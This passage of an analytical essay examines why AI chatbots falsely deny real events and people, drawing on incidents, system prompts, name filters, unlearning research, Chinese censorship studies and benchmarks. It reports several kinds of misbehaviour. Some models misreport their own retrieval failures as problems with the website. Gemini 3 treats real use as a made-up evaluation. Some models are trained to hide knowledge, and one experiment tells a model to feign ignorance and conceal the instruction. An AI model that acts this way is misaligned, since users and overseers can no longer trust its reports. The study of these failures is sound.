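Wired and the Tow Center were partly judging different things. Wired was right to warn readers that a model without web access can't report this morning's news. But when a company advertises live search, CJR is right to call a failure to search on a plain news question "a product defect". Better routing of questions to search would not prevent every false denial, because users can turn search off, as Karpathy did by accident, and a search can fail.

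In October 2026, Rob Tow asked ChatGPT to examine documents on his own website, as he describes in *An Epistemic Failure* (2026). ChatGPT said that some pages could not be reached and attributed this to blocked crawlers and server restrictions, but Tow could open the pages himself. ChatGPT's own retrieval had failed, and it reported this as a problem with the site. The error is similar to a model saying that something does not exist because it has no record of it, but it involves a search tool instead of memory.

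### Why a cutoff does not justify a denial

When a model answers without searching, its training cutoff gives it no reason to say that a later event didn't happen. The model will recall nothing about the event whether it happened or not. The two chances in the formula from the first section are therefore equal, and the failure to recall the event does not change the odds that it happened.

The event might still be unlikely in itself, as a surprise raid on a foreign capital certainly is. But the user's question is evidence too. Suppose the chance of such a raid in the period since the cutoff was 1 in 200, and people are 100 times as likely to ask why it happened if it really did. The odds that it happened are then

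1:199 × 100 ≈ 1:2,

which is a probability of about 33%. With these made-up numbers, a flat denial would be wrong one time in three. "I can't know, because my information ends in September 2024" would be correct either way. A pasted newspaper passage or a list of news reports should raise the probability further.

The denials therefore seem to need a further assumption, that little or no time has passed since the cutoff. In April 2026, for example, ChatGPT wrote that news of Maduro's capture "would dominate every front page" and treated the absence of such reports as proof that it hadn't happened. That is a good argument about 2023, since the training data would include that year's front pages. It fails for January 2026 because the front pages did carry the story but were not in the training data.

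Gemini 3's reasoning traces provide evidence for the same assumption. A reasoning trace is the working text a model produces before its reply, which Google shows users in summarised form. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes its author asking the model to edit a non-fiction newsletter about recent events in AI. The system prompt, the text a developer places before the conversation, gave the date as 18 November 2025. In the trace, the model nevertheless called the newsletter "a purely fictional scenario with 2025 as the date" and treated GPT-5, which OpenAI had released that August, as part of an "imagined future".

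In another chat, the author had Gemini 3 look for recent news and then asked whether it was in an evaluation (a test set up by researchers). In its trace, the model denied that Gemini 3 existed. The post concludes that the model often mistakes ordinary use for a test in which everything around it is made up.

These traces suggest how a model can have the right date and still reject what follows from it. They are also evidence that the simplest remedy, telling the model the date, may not be enough. Bing's chatbot stated the correct date in the same message that said the film was not yet out. A denial in a trace may not appear in the reply, though. Gemini 3 called the newsletter fiction in its trace but kept editing it, and a user who never opened the trace might have noticed nothing wrong.

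### What developers tell their models

Anthropic's *System Prompts* publishes the instructions given to Claude in its apps. The versions for Sonnet 4.6 (February 2026) and Opus 4.7 (April 2026) give the model its training data cutoff and instruct it to answer as a well-informed person from the cutoff month would if talking to someone from the current date. This wording distinguishes the present from the end of the training data, which the chatbots that denied recent events failed to do.

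Both prompts also state that Claude "often can't know either way" about later events and should tell the user so. If search is off, Claude should suggest turning it on. It also "avoids agreeing with or denying claims" about anything after the cutoff, because it can't verify them without search.

PromptLayer, a company that makes software for managing prompts, compared successive versions of Claude's system prompt and found that an earlier one, from late 2024, told Claude never to say that events were "unverified, rumors, alleged, or inaccurate". With Sonnet 4.5, the instruction for current news changed from stating the cutoff to searching automatically. *Claude Opus 4.7 — System Prompt Diff*, an unofficial comparison by elvec1o, found a new section called "search_first" at the top of the behaviour instructions in April 2026, covering any factual question about the present-day world. The published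 Opus 4.7 prompt does not open with that section, so the public version may not be everything the model receives.

Anthropic also corrected one specific fact in its prompt for Claude 4.6, which stated that Donald Trump was the current president and had been inaugurated on 20 January 2025. According to the software developer Simon Willison, the model would otherwise deny that Trump was president. He attributes this to the model's knowledge cutoff, combined with its having learned that Trump falsely claimed to have won the 2020 election. The true statement that Trump was president in 2025 resembled that well-known false claim. Anthropic removed this statement from the prompt for Opus 4.7, whose cutoff is January 2026.

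The published wording is weak evidence of how well it works. In an earlier post, Willison compares a system prompt to warning signs, which suggest that somebody once did what they forbid. On that reading, the prompts are good evidence that Claude used to make this error, but not that it has stopped. Claude's correct answer about Maduro is consistent with the instruction to search automatically. But Google's chatbot also answered correctly, and one reply isn't enough to separate the effect of a prompt from that of training or routing. A proper trial would involve asking the same model the same questions about real and invented recent events, with and without the wording, and with search off.

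Even wording that works well doesn't reach every user of the model. Anthropic notes that its updates to these prompts do not apply to the API, which other companies use to build Claude into their own products. Those companies have to write their own instructions about later events.

### How often it happens

None of these reports gives a false denial rate, because none counts the questions that chatbots answered correctly. CBS News found a dozen posts in which Grok said that Kirk was alive. The rate would be at least 12% if Grok replied to 100 questions about his condition that day, but at least about 0.1% if it replied to 10,000. Kaplan's "small number of cases" also comes without a total. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1205*, which covers the Kirk case, records what the chatbots reportedly said and can't be used to measure a rate either.

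The cases are also a skewed sample. All the users could tell that the chatbot was wrong because they already knew the news, the date or who their mayor was. Someone who asks about a recent by-election abroad and reads that no such election took place may simply accept it. Public reports therefore over-represent very famous events, which are easy to look up, and may miss less famous ones almost entirely. They also include too many dramatic arguments relative to brief denials, and too many cases from widely used products, so the number of ChatGPT cases here is not evidence that ChatGPT makes the error more often than its competitors.

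News organisations run larger and more regular tests of chatbots, but most of these tests use false claims, so they can't reveal false denials. In the month of the Maduro raid, NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) tested 11 chatbots, including ChatGPT-5.2 and Perplexity, on ten false claims about topics in the news, and found that they repeated the claims more than 28% of the time. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026), which involved work with NewsGuard, used questions based on false narratives spread by China, Iran and Russia, and found that the chatbots mostly debunked them. Full Fact (2026) asked about fake content and false claims circulating online.

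## Names and events suppressed on purpose

Developers sometimes deliberately keep a real person out of a chatbot's answers because of lawsuits, privacy law or government censorship. The chatbot may then deny that the person exists, refuse to discuss them, or claim not to know of them. A reply such as "I'm not familiar with that name" is false if the model has the information, but it doesn't deny that the person exists.

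### Robby Starbuck's complaint against Meta

In August 2024 the American activist Robby Starbuck found that the chatbot Meta AI was linking him to the riot at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. He says he was in Tennessee that day. His lawyer demanded a correction at once, but according to Starbuck's complaint, *Starbuck v Meta* (2025), the chatbot was still repeating the accusation in December. The complaint alleges that Meta eventually "fixed" the problem by "wiping Mr. Starbuck's name from its written responses altogether".

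The complaint also says that Meta wiped him "from existence" on its website, but the replies it quotes are only refusals to answer. In April 2025, Meta AI responded to questions about him with "Sorry, I can't help you with this request right now." Meta's generic reply about the Trump shooting was also a refusal.

The refusal did not stop the accusation. That same month, Starbuck asked Meta AI who had changed diversity policies at IBM, Walmart and Tractor Supply. The chatbot named him and said in its next reply that he had been involved in the riot. Meta AI's voice feature added that he had pleaded guilty to disorderly conduct. These are Starbuck's allegations, but Meta's Joel Kaplan apologised and admitted that the fix "didn't address the underlying problem", as Parvini reported in *Robby Starbuck files defamation lawsuit against Meta* (2025).

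Two competing chatbots, ChatGPT and Grok, handled the accusation better by correcting it without withholding information about Starbuck. The complaint reproduces replies from both stating that they had found no evidence he was at the Capitol and tracing the claim to Meta AI. This approach might not work as well for a private person, because both chatbots relied on news coverage and public records.

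### The names that stopped ChatGPT

In November 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT stopped mid-response whenever it had to write the name "David Mayer". Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) lists five more names with the same effect: Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber and Guido Scorza. ChatGPT replied "I'm unable to produce a response" or reported an error, then ended the session.

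Ars Technica attributes the suppression of these names to an output filter, a separate program that checks the model's text against a list before the user sees it and stops the reply if it finds a match. The filter does not change the model itself. Developers who used OpenAI's models through its API could still get replies containing all the names.

The filter matches a string of letters, so it affects everyone named David Mayer. Ars Technica points out that hundreds or thousands of people may share the name, and that a teacher with a pupil called David Mayer could not get help sorting a class list. According to Futurism's *Blame John Mayer*, ChatGPT would not acknowledge the name when one user entered it as their own. The prompt engineer Riley Goodside showed that the name could also halt a chat when it appeared in faint type inside an image.

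Name filters can also miss replies they should block. Starbuck's question about diversity policies, for example, never mentioned his name. A more precise filter would have to work out whom a reply is about and whether the claim is false, which is much harder than matching a name.

OpenAI explained only the David Mayer block, telling the Guardian that one of its tools had "mistakenly flagged this name", and lifted it. It did not answer Ars Technica's questions about the others. Defamation is the most likely reason for at least some of them. ChatGPT had falsely accused Hood of bribery and Turley, a law professor, of sexual harassment. OpenAI agreed in April 2023 to filter out the false statements about Hood, and a reader of Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names* noticed the block on Hood's name about a month after Hood threatened to sue. But Turley had not sued and said OpenAI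 never contacted him, while ChatGPT did not block the name of Mark Walters, who did sue.

In all these cases, the user got no answer. An error message is a poor way to withhold one because it makes a deliberate block look like a technical fault.

### Is silence a fair remedy?

People whom a chatbot falsely accuses of a crime have good reason to want it to stop. The developer may have no reliable way to correct the model, but blocking the person's name is quick and adds no new falsehood. The law professor James Grimmelmann told Parvini that companies cannot avoid liability for defamation "just by slapping a disclaimer on", and called preventing such errors "an honestly difficult problem".

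Starbuck objects in his complaint that a refusal makes users wonder what he did to get banned. Feigned ignorance or a false denial would avoid that suspicion, but either could mislead an employer or client who was checking whether he was who he said he was. A neutral notice such as "I can't give information about people with this name" would be better than both, because users would know to look elsewhere and the notice doesn't imply wrongdoing.

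### How machine unlearning works

Machine unlearning tries to change the model so that it no longer produces the chosen knowledge, whereas a filter leaves that knowledge intact. *RWKU* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2024) cites the "right to be forgotten" in European privacy law as one reason for unlearning. Retraining a large model from scratch without someone's data would be the straightforward solution, but it costs too much.

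One common method, gradient ascent, runs ordinary training in reverse. Training normally adjusts a model to make the texts it learns from more probable. Gradient ascent takes texts *x* about the person and minimises

average of log *p*(*x*),

where *p*(*x*) is the probability that the model gives to the text. A variant called negative preference optimisation (NPO) also lowers this probability, but measures the change against the original model. Rejection tuning trains the model to answer questions about the person with "I do not know the answer" or something similar. Jin and colleagues compare these methods with a simple instruction that tells an unchanged model to answer "as if you never knew about" the person and to keep this secret.

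They tested the methods by trying to make an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 forget famous people. They also asked about neighbouring facts that the model was supposed to keep. For example, a model that has forgotten Stephen King should not know who wrote *The Shining*, but should still know who played Jack Torrance in the film. The scores below show how much of the correct answer's wording appeared in the replies, from 0 to 100, averaged over 100 people.

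| Method | Questions about the person | Fill-in-the-blank sentences about the person | Questions about neighbouring facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.4 | 85.9 | 85.3 |
| Gradient ascent | 31.6 | 39.1 | 73.6 |
| NPO | 21.0 | 33.4 | 69.9 |
| Rejection tuning | 13.4 | 72.7 | 45.6 |
| Instruction only | 1.9 | 26.2 | 46.5 |

A perfect method would bring the first two scores close to zero and leave the last at 85.3. All four methods lowered the score for neighbouring facts. Rejection tuning and the instruction worked best on direct questions, but they also lowered that score the most, by almost half.

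The scores for rejection tuning also suggest that the model still had knowledge it denied having. After the tuning, it seldom answered questions about the person, but it completed fill-in-the-blank items almost as well as before. It had mostly learned to answer questions with "I do not know".

Researchers sometimes instruct a model to feign ignorance. One experiment in *Cortex* gives a model a list of ten people, including Stephen King and Confucius, and tells it to "Feign Complete Ignorance" and hide the instruction. The prompt suggests replies such as "I don't know who that is", which do not deny that Confucius existed. The experiment used this instruction as a baseline for comparison, so it is not evidence that any company does the same in a product.

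### False denials as a side effect

Unlearning can also produce a false denial that nobody intended. Jin and colleagues give sample replies from a model trained with NPO to forget the businessman Mark Cuban. The model was asked about a related fact, how much Yahoo had paid for Broadcast.com. The answer is $5.7 billion, but the model replied, "Yahoo! did not acquire Broadcast.com," and invented a purchase by EarthLink. In another sample, a model trained to forget Taylor Swift was asked which school she had attended in Wyomissing. It replied that the actor Taylor Lautner, not Swift, had gone to school there.

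These samples are too few to show how common such denials are. The scores can't show it either, because a false denial such as "Yahoo! did not acquire Broadcast.com" contains none of the correct answer's wording and so scores no better than "I don't know". Some of the damage to neighbouring facts may therefore consist of false denials.

The *TOFU* benchmark (2024) uses 200 fictional authors instead of real people. GPT-4 generated their biographies and wrote 20 questions and answers about each. Researchers train a model on all the questions and answers, then try to make it forget a portion of the authors, such as 10%, and retain the rest. They can compare the result with a model that was never trained on the forgotten authors.

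In an example from *What Should Remain After Forgetting?* (2026), unlearning changed what a model said about Jaime Vasquez, a true crime author it was meant to remember. The comparison model correctly said that Vasquez wrote true crime. After one kind of unlearning, the model omitted the genre and said only that Vasquez's books focused on "engaging narratives" in various literary forms. After NPO, it wrongly said that Vasquez wrote fiction, but neither reply denied that the author existed.

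Unlearning can also damage knowledge well beyond related facts. *ZJUKLAB at SemEval-2025 Task 4* (2025) describes one team's entry in an unlearning competition. The model's score on 50 common-knowledge questions, such as what the capital of France is, fell from 0.88 to 0.35, and it sometimes answered with only a string of sixes. *DUSK* (2025) found that almost all the unlearning methods it tested substantially damaged knowledge found in both the material to be forgotten and the material to be kept.

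*Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) proposes that the more severe failures happen because the training penalises the whole text, including words that have little to do with the fact the model should forget. In the question "When did Samuel Paty get killed?", only the name and "killed" are closely tied to that fact, but the model may also stop responding properly to "when" and "did", which appear in many other questions.

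The target knowledge often survives despite this damage. *ShadowBench* (2026) found that models could work out the names of well-known people they were supposed to have forgotten and use them in their reasoning, with a leakage rate above 74%. *What Does It Mean to Forget a Person?* (2026) reports a similar problem in models that handle both images and text. A model might fail to give a fact about a person but still name the person when given the fact, much as Meta AI named Starbuck when he asked about diversity policies. An unlearned model's "I don't know" is therefore poor evidence that the knowledge is gone.

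### Political subjects in Chinese models

Chinese rules issued in 2023 require generative AI to uphold "core socialist values" and ban, among other things, content that harms the nation's image. Companies must pass a security assessment before releasing public-facing services that could influence opinion, so they have little choice but to comply. Unlike defamation or privacy blocks, which aim to protect the person whose name disappears, political censorship often hides dissidents who want the public to hear about them.

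Pan and Xu, in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, usually 100 times each. When they asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek about 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The American models (GPT and Llama) refused at most 3% of the time. The gap was much smaller on 30 less sensitive questions, so differences in general ability can't fully explain it. Pan and Xu caution that their study does not prove that Chinese regulations caused the refusals.

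The study measured false answers separately from refusals, counting a reply as "completely inaccurate" if it failed to convey the key parts of the correct answer. The rate was about 22% for DeepSeek and 8% for BaiChuan and ChatGLM, compared with 6–10% for the GPT models. BaiChuan refused far more often than DeepSeek but gave fewer completely inaccurate answers.

The inaccurate replies took three forms. Some avoided the subject, as when an answer about internet censorship left out the Great Firewall. Others were fabrications, such as a claim that Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Chinese winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, was a Japanese scientist known for nuclear weapons technology. The third form, which Pan and Xu call refutation, comes closest to a false denial of existence. When they asked about "the pro-democracy activist Wei Jingsheng", one Chinese model replied that there was "currently no official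 information in China indicating that he is a democracy activist". This reply casts doubt on Wei's activism but not on his existence. It may be literally true, since it refers only to official information in China.

Neither measure gives a false denial rate. The refusal measure detects phrases such as "I cannot" and "I do not know" in short replies, so it combines refusals with real or feigned ignorance. The inaccuracy measure combines all three kinds of inaccurate reply. Pan and Xu have published their data, so another researcher could count the denials.

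In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) asked 14 models from Western countries, China and Russia about 2,371 political figures in six languages. Of 156,486 replies, 3.3% were refusals and 8.8% were hallucinations, defined as replies that did not broadly match the person's Wikipedia page. A statement that a politician did not exist would probably count as a hallucination. Noels and colleagues left hallucinations out of their analysis of censorship because they thought companies were unlikely to deliberately steer a model to hallucinate.

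Later evidence casts doubt on that assumption. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, found that Alibaba's Qwen3 models frequently made false statements about subjects such as the Tiananmen protests but occasionally answered correctly. They conclude that training taught the models to suppress knowledge they have. We can't tell from the study how often this happens in ordinary use, because the researchers selected the questions that had produced the least accurate answers.

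The occasional correct answers show that the models had learned the facts, but they don't prove that a developer trained them to say something false. Training text that contained both state propaganda and independent accounts could also produce mixed answers. Fortune (2026) reports research suggesting that China's controlled media may influence American models too, with no evidence that Beijing deliberately manipulated them. Training text probably doesn't fully explain the refusals, since Pan and Xu found that switching from Chinese to English changed the refusal rate much less than switching from a Chinese model to a foreign one. They did not report the same comparison for false statements, so it is harder to tell whether those are deliberate.

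## Tests that mix real and invented names

News reports and lawsuits can show that false denials happen, but measuring how often requires a controlled test. In two tests that gave models both real and invented items, *PhantomBench* and the HalluLens benchmark by Bang and colleagues, some models withheld answers about real items as well as invented ones. In two other tests, which used requests for recommendations and questions about photographs, models wrongly objected to about 1% or less of valid questions. The two pairs differ in whether the model had to rely on its memory and in what the graders counted.

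### How PhantomBench invents a concept

*PhantomBench* contains 62,411 invented concepts, which Haeji Jung and Hila Gonen built out of real ones. Of these, 36,901 are technical terms from medicine, science and law. The other 25,510 are names, mostly of events such as festivals, elections and battles. To protect privacy, Jung and Gonen left out names that probably belonged to people, so their results may not carry over to denials that real people exist.

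A program makes invented terms by splitting real words at common prefixes and suffixes and joining the pieces. For example, "enteric" and "macromolecule" become "entermolecule", which then replaces "nuclear" in "nuclear chemistry" to make "entermolecule chemistry". The program makes invented names by attaching a rarer word, such as "Wagner", to a common pattern from the same category, such as "Battle for".

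The program then searched Dolma, a collection of 3.4 billion documents, for each of 109,573 candidate names in four styles of capitalisation. It discarded the 31,001 that appeared at least once. Removing some of the names that repeated the same pattern left 62,411.

Absence from Dolma does not prove that something doesn't exist. The collection stops in 2023, and 3,402 of the discarded candidates appeared in it only once, so it probably lacks some other real terms. Jung and Gonen had Gemini 2.5 Flash look up 2,260 of the surviving concepts with Google Search, and it flagged 104 (4.6%) as existing. If those flags are right, a model that denied one of the 104 made a false denial that was scored as correct. A second check found 156 of the 2,260 (6.9%) in Dolma under slightly different wording, such as "vibration coefficients" for "vibratory coefficients", though some of these variants meant something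 else. Removing the concepts that either check flagged changed the results by only about a third of a percentage point on average.

Some of the invented terms also make sense, even if nobody has written them down. Levamisole, for example, is a real drug that can cause skin reactions, so explaining the invented term "levamisole dermatitis" as skin inflammation caused by the drug is arguably correct. The benchmark counts that explanation as a hallucination and would give credit for a denial.

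### Asking whether a concept exists, or assuming that it does

Each concept appears in an existence question, such as "Is 'X' a real term?", and in presupposing questions about its meaning, date and place, such as "Where was 'X' discovered?" An LLM judge decides only whether the model abstained. The hallucination rate is

replies that did not abstain ÷ all replies,

so answering "yes" to an existence question counts as a hallucination, just as inventing a date does.

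The study covers 23 models. Six small open models answered questions about all 62,411 concepts, and the rest about subsets. The table gives the six models' hallucination rates, averaged over 17 sources of terms and names.

| Model | Existence | Meaning | Date | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10% | 14% | 1% | 4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 5% | 11% | 9% | 11% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 5% | 14% | 9% | 14% |
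| Gemma 2 9B | 8% | 25% | 13% | 21% |
| Mistral 7B | 23% | 51% | 24% | 39% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 46% | 87% | 77% | 84% |

On average, the six models accepted an invented concept 16% of the time when asked whether it existed, but 33% of the time when asked what it meant. The gap was much wider for GPT-OSS 20B, an OpenAI model that reasons before answering. On its low reasoning setting, it accepted about 5% of invented names when asked whether they existed, but 80% when asked where the thing was or took place.

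Most models therefore seem less likely to deny that something exists when the user's question assumes it does. If the same holds for real things, asking whether something exists should produce more false denials than asking a question that assumes it does. Llama 3.1 8B was an exception to this pattern, abstaining more often when asked for a date than when asked whether the concept existed.

Models also hallucinated slightly more about invented concepts with plausible-looking names, with correlations of about 0.2. If the same pattern holds for real names, models would be more likely to deny the existence of real things with odd names, but that is a guess, because the analysis covered only invented concepts.

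Some abstentions still contained errors. Jung and Gonen read 64 abstentions closely and found that 23 contained specific claims about related things. Of those 23, 11 included information that was wrong or referred to something that doesn't exist.

### Common and rare real concepts

Jung and Gonen also asked eight models about real concepts to test whether they abstain selectively. "Common" concepts appeared at least 500 times in Dolma and "rare" ones no more than 15 times. Many of the models abstained far more on invented concepts than on common ones. But the three that abstained most on invented concepts (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Qwen 3 8B) also tended to abstain more than the others on common ones, so they may have scored well partly because they abstain more in general.

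The results for rare concepts are more worrying. Jung and Gonen calculated abstention rates for every combination of eight models, four question types and two sets of concepts (terms and names), which gave 64 rates each for invented, rare and common concepts. The rates for invented concepts correlated at more than 0.75 with those for rare real ones, but at only about 0.3 with those for common ones. They conclude that researchers can use invented concepts in place of rare ones to study how models behave.

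That conclusion needs some care, because two rates can be correlated without being equal. If every model abstained exactly half as often on rare concepts as on invented ones, the correlation would be perfect, but the models would still partly distinguish the two.

The content of the abstentions provides separate evidence. A judge sorted them into five types: expressing uncertainty, suggesting another name that the user might have meant, asking for context, guessing at a meaning from the parts of the name, and accepting that the concept exists without giving the requested detail. The researchers then compared the mix of types for two kinds of concept, using

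distance = ½ × Σ |*p*ₖ − *q*ₖ|,

where *p*ₖ and *q*ₖ are the shares of type *k* among the abstentions for each kind. The distance is 0 if the mixes are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common. For Qwen 2.5 7B, it was 0.04 between invented and rare concepts and 0.42 between invented and common ones. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the figures were 0.17 and 0.55. In all eight models, the mix for invented concepts was closer to the mix for rare ones than to the mix for common ones.

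OLMo 7B was trained on Dolma, so the counts of 15 and 500 describe its own training text, whereas for the other models they are only estimates. OLMo's mix of abstentions was almost the same for rare concepts as for invented ones (a distance of 0.05, compared with 0.30 between invented and common ones). A few mentions in the training text may do little to change how a model responds to a name.

Human annotators agreed only moderately on how to apply the five types, scoring 0.41 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, so small differences in the distances mean little. But the gaps between rare and common concepts are mostly large.

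For common concepts, a larger share of the abstentions accepted that the concept existed. Many of these were probably reasonable, since an abstract term may have no place of discovery. For rare concepts, the replies looked more like those for invented ones. Some may have been close to false denials, particularly those suggesting that the user meant something else. For example, ChatGPT suggested that Earp was thinking of the Sakharov Prize.

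It is not clear how many of the abstentions were false denials. The main judge counts any reply that "points out issues in the user's question" as an abstention, so it doesn't separate denials from hedges. The five finer types don't include flat denial, so a judge would probably have to classify "no such term exists" as uncertainty.

The abstention rate on existence questions about real concepts would come closest to a false denial rate. *PhantomBench* plots abstention on real concepts but gives no figure for existence questions alone. Even that figure would include some honest answers, because one version of the question asks "Have you heard of the term 'X'?", and "no" may be true. A researcher with the stored replies could calculate a false denial rate by excluding that version and labeling the denials.

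### Unanswered Wikipedia questions in HalluLens

Bang and colleagues measured excessive caution with a separate set of 5,000 questions generated from Wikipedia pages, such as "Who relieved General Douglas MacArthur in April 1951?" They assumed that the models had been trained on Wikipedia and should therefore be able to answer. If a model said it lacked the knowledge, they counted the reply as a "false refusal", although such a reply is usually an admission of ignorance.

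The invented names in the comparison include 8,000 made by swapping words between the names of real species and medicines, such as the animal name "Penapis lusitanica". Language models made up another 1,950 names of businesses, events and products. A model fails on one of these invented items if its reply treats the thing as real.

The table shows eight of the 13 models, all from 2024. The last column is the share of invented names on which the model abstained minus the share of Wikipedia questions on which it abstained, calculated before rounding. Selectivity is the same subtraction for denials.

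| Model | Abstained on Wikipedia questions | Accepted invented names | Difference in abstention (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4% | 42% | 54 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 16% | 30% | 54 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 20% | 41% | 39 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 57% | 7% | 36 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 57% | 37% | 6 |
| Mistral 7B | 8% | 86% | 6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83% | 13% | 4 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 64% | 40% | −3 |

Llama 3.1 405B accepted the fewest invented names, but it also left more than half of the Wikipedia questions unanswered. Bang and colleagues describe the rates of acceptance and abstention as roughly inverse, and the Llama and Mistral models fit that description. But the trade-off isn't fixed. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Haiku accepted about the same share of invented names, yet GPT-4o abstained on 4% of the Wikipedia questions and Haiku on 64%.

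The differences in the last column probably understate how well the models tell real things from invented ones, because the Wikipedia questions are harder. They ask for a particular detail, such as who played the flute on "Living in the Material World", while the questions about invented names ask only for a description. A model may be able to describe the record without being able to name the flautist. The Llama and Claude models abstained more on questions from less prominent pages, whereas GPT-4o seldom abstained at any level of prominence.

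The grading separates false denials from false refusals. Bang and colleagues do not count a reply that tries to correct the user as a refusal, because every Wikipedia question is valid. "There is no such record" would therefore count as a wrong answer, so false denials are mixed in with other errors, as in SimpleQA. The 83% false refusal rate for Llama 3.1 8B should contain hardly any denials, so it measures unhelpful caution rather than false statements.

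A model can also succeed on the invented names without recognising that they are invented. The Gemma models refused to discuss both real and invented medicines, so they got credit for refusing questions about the invented ones.

### Valid requests with the facts supplied

Models look much less sceptical in tests that supply the relevant facts. In *RPCBench*, Chen, Wu and Chang (2026) gave 11 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, requests for recommendations along with data about the user and the available items. Some requests contained a flaw. In one pair, the valid request names The New Press as the publisher of the book *Letters of Transit*, which matches the data, and the flawed version names Harvard University Press.

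The comparison used 400 such pairs, which gave 4,400 replies to each kind of request. The models found fault with 24 of the valid requests (0.55%) and noticed the flaw in 2,176 of the flawed ones (49.45%). They objected to flawed requests about 90 times as often as to valid ones, so they weren't simply agreeing with everything. The false denial rate in this test can't be much above 0.55%, and it is probably lower, because the 24 could include other complaints, such as that a request was too vague.

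The way the researchers prepared the requests may have helped keep the error rate low. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, two of the 11 models tested, wrote the requests and reviewed each other's work, discarding any that were unnatural or poorly supported. They might also have discarded valid requests that language models tend to treat as invalid.

Ma, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *FPCO-Dialog*, found a similarly low rate with photographs. They asked 20 models ten questions about each of 1,080 images. The first three questions described the object correctly, and the other seven used a wrong description, for example calling a train a bus. The models made unneeded corrections in about 1% of their replies to the first three questions, or roughly 650 of 64,800. Some of these corrections may have been justified, because the grading models did not see the images and took the description as correct.

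When the description was wrong, the models corrected the object's identity 56% of the time, an attribute such as its colour 41% of the time, and its location 15% of the time. A reply such as "There is no bus in the image" is a true denial of existence, which the model can check against the picture.

### A direct rating of real things

*Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026), a study of how to change what a model believes, includes an experiment closer to an existence question. Its final test set has 50 real entities, 49 fictional ones and 47 made-up ones, such as "Dornwick Plateau". For each entity, the researchers averaged the probability that a model gave to the answer "real" over several ways of asking. They kept only real entities with an average above 0.5 and fictional or made-up ones with an average below 0.5.

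The model had trouble with five entities, four made up and one fictional, so it apparently misjudged none of the real ones. That is encouraging, but a sample of 50 without an error is still compatible with a false denial rate of about 6% on similar items. Averaging could also hide denials that appear only with certain wordings. The test covered only one model and used entities that the researchers had chosen for another purpose.

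### Why the results differ

Newer models may partly explain the low rates, since most of the models in HalluLens and PhantomBench are older or smaller than GPT-5.5. But the age of the models can't be the whole explanation, because Llama 3.1 8B was tested in both of those and in Chen and colleagues' test, and its results varied widely. It abstained on 83% of the Wikipedia questions and about 93% of the questions about invented concepts, but flagged only 19% of the flawed recommendation requests. Even if all 24 of the unjustified complaints had come from this model, its error rate on its 400 valid requests would have been 6%.

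The tests count different things, which is part of the answer. HalluLens counts how often a model says "I don't know", while the recommendation and photograph tests count how often a model tells the user something is wrong. A model could easily say it doesn't know about half of all real things and deny the existence of almost none of them, so a high abstention rate is not evidence of an equally high false denial rate.

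Memory probably matters too. The model doesn't need to recall anything when the prompt gives a book's publisher or the picture shows a train. Calderon and colleagues found that obscurity makes recall much harder, which fits the similarity between rare and invented concepts in *PhantomBench*. A researcher could separate the effect of memory from the effect of counting by asking about the same rare concepts with and without a passage that mentions them, and recording denials separately each time.

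Web search could supply such a passage, but it is least reliable for the things whose existence models are most likely to deny. Jung and Gonen report that search often helps commercial chatbots abstain on invented concepts, probably because it finds nothing. They warn that searches in languages other than English may find too little about real concepts and so lead models to abstain on those too.

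If familiarity does drive false denials, an overall rate can look reassuring while hiding a serious problem. Suppose a model denies 0.5% of common things and 20% of rare ones, and one question in 20 concerns something rare. Its overall false denial rate is

0.95 × 0.5% + 0.05 × 20% ≈ 1.5%,

which is close to the rate of unneeded corrections in the photograph test. Yet rare things would account for about two-thirds of its false denials, and someone asking about one of them would get a false denial one time in five.

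## What models do when a user states a truth or objects

Most tests with real and invented names grade a model's first reply to a question. In ordinary conversation, users also say what they remember and object when an answer looks wrong. A model might then falsely deny that something exists, either by rejecting a user's true statement or by taking back its own correct answer when the user disputes it. Several studies measure how often models take back correct answers, but almost all the evidence on questions of existence comes from one blogger's experiment.

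### The same fact asked three ways

In July 2026, the blogger shubhamg spent about $50 on roughly 2,200 calls to Anthropic's Claude models. Before collecting data, shubhamg published a plan that fixed the facts, the predictions and the grading rules. Each main test fact had a tempting wrong answer. For example, Jerry takes a polygraph test in the *Seinfeld* episode "The Beard", but George seems more likely because he is the show's habitual liar.

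The blogger asked about each fact with no premise, with a true premise and with a false one, which helps to separate a bad memory from a tendency to argue or agree. Claude Opus 4.8 made only one error in 180 neatly typed questions about the polygraph with no premise. But when the user correctly named Jerry in a message full of typos, the model replied in 19 of 30 tries that the user was wrong. Sonnet 4.6 agreed with the user's true version in 31 of 36 tries but named the wrong character all 36 times when given no premise, so a correct reply to a true premise can be mere agreement.

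When Opus 4.8 erred, it rebutted the user with made-up details, such as a girlfriend for George, but did not deny that the scene existed. The errors also depended heavily on which fact the user stated, since similarly confused wording produced none on five better-known facts. Opus 5, which Anthropic released just before the blogger published, made the *Seinfeld* error in two of 30 tries.

### Denials and doubts about true statements

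The denials turned up later, when the blogger arranged a re-reading of about 900 replies to questions with premises.

| Subject | Replies | How often |
|---|---|---|
| An obscure *Frasier* episode | Knew of no such episode | 2–3 of 5 |
| The breaking of the White Witch's wand in Narnia | Rejected the user's false version, then denied that anyone breaks the wand | 3 of 5 |
| A finding about the wreck of the *Empress of Ireland* | Disputed the finding, called it "alleged" or asked for sources | 5 of 5 |
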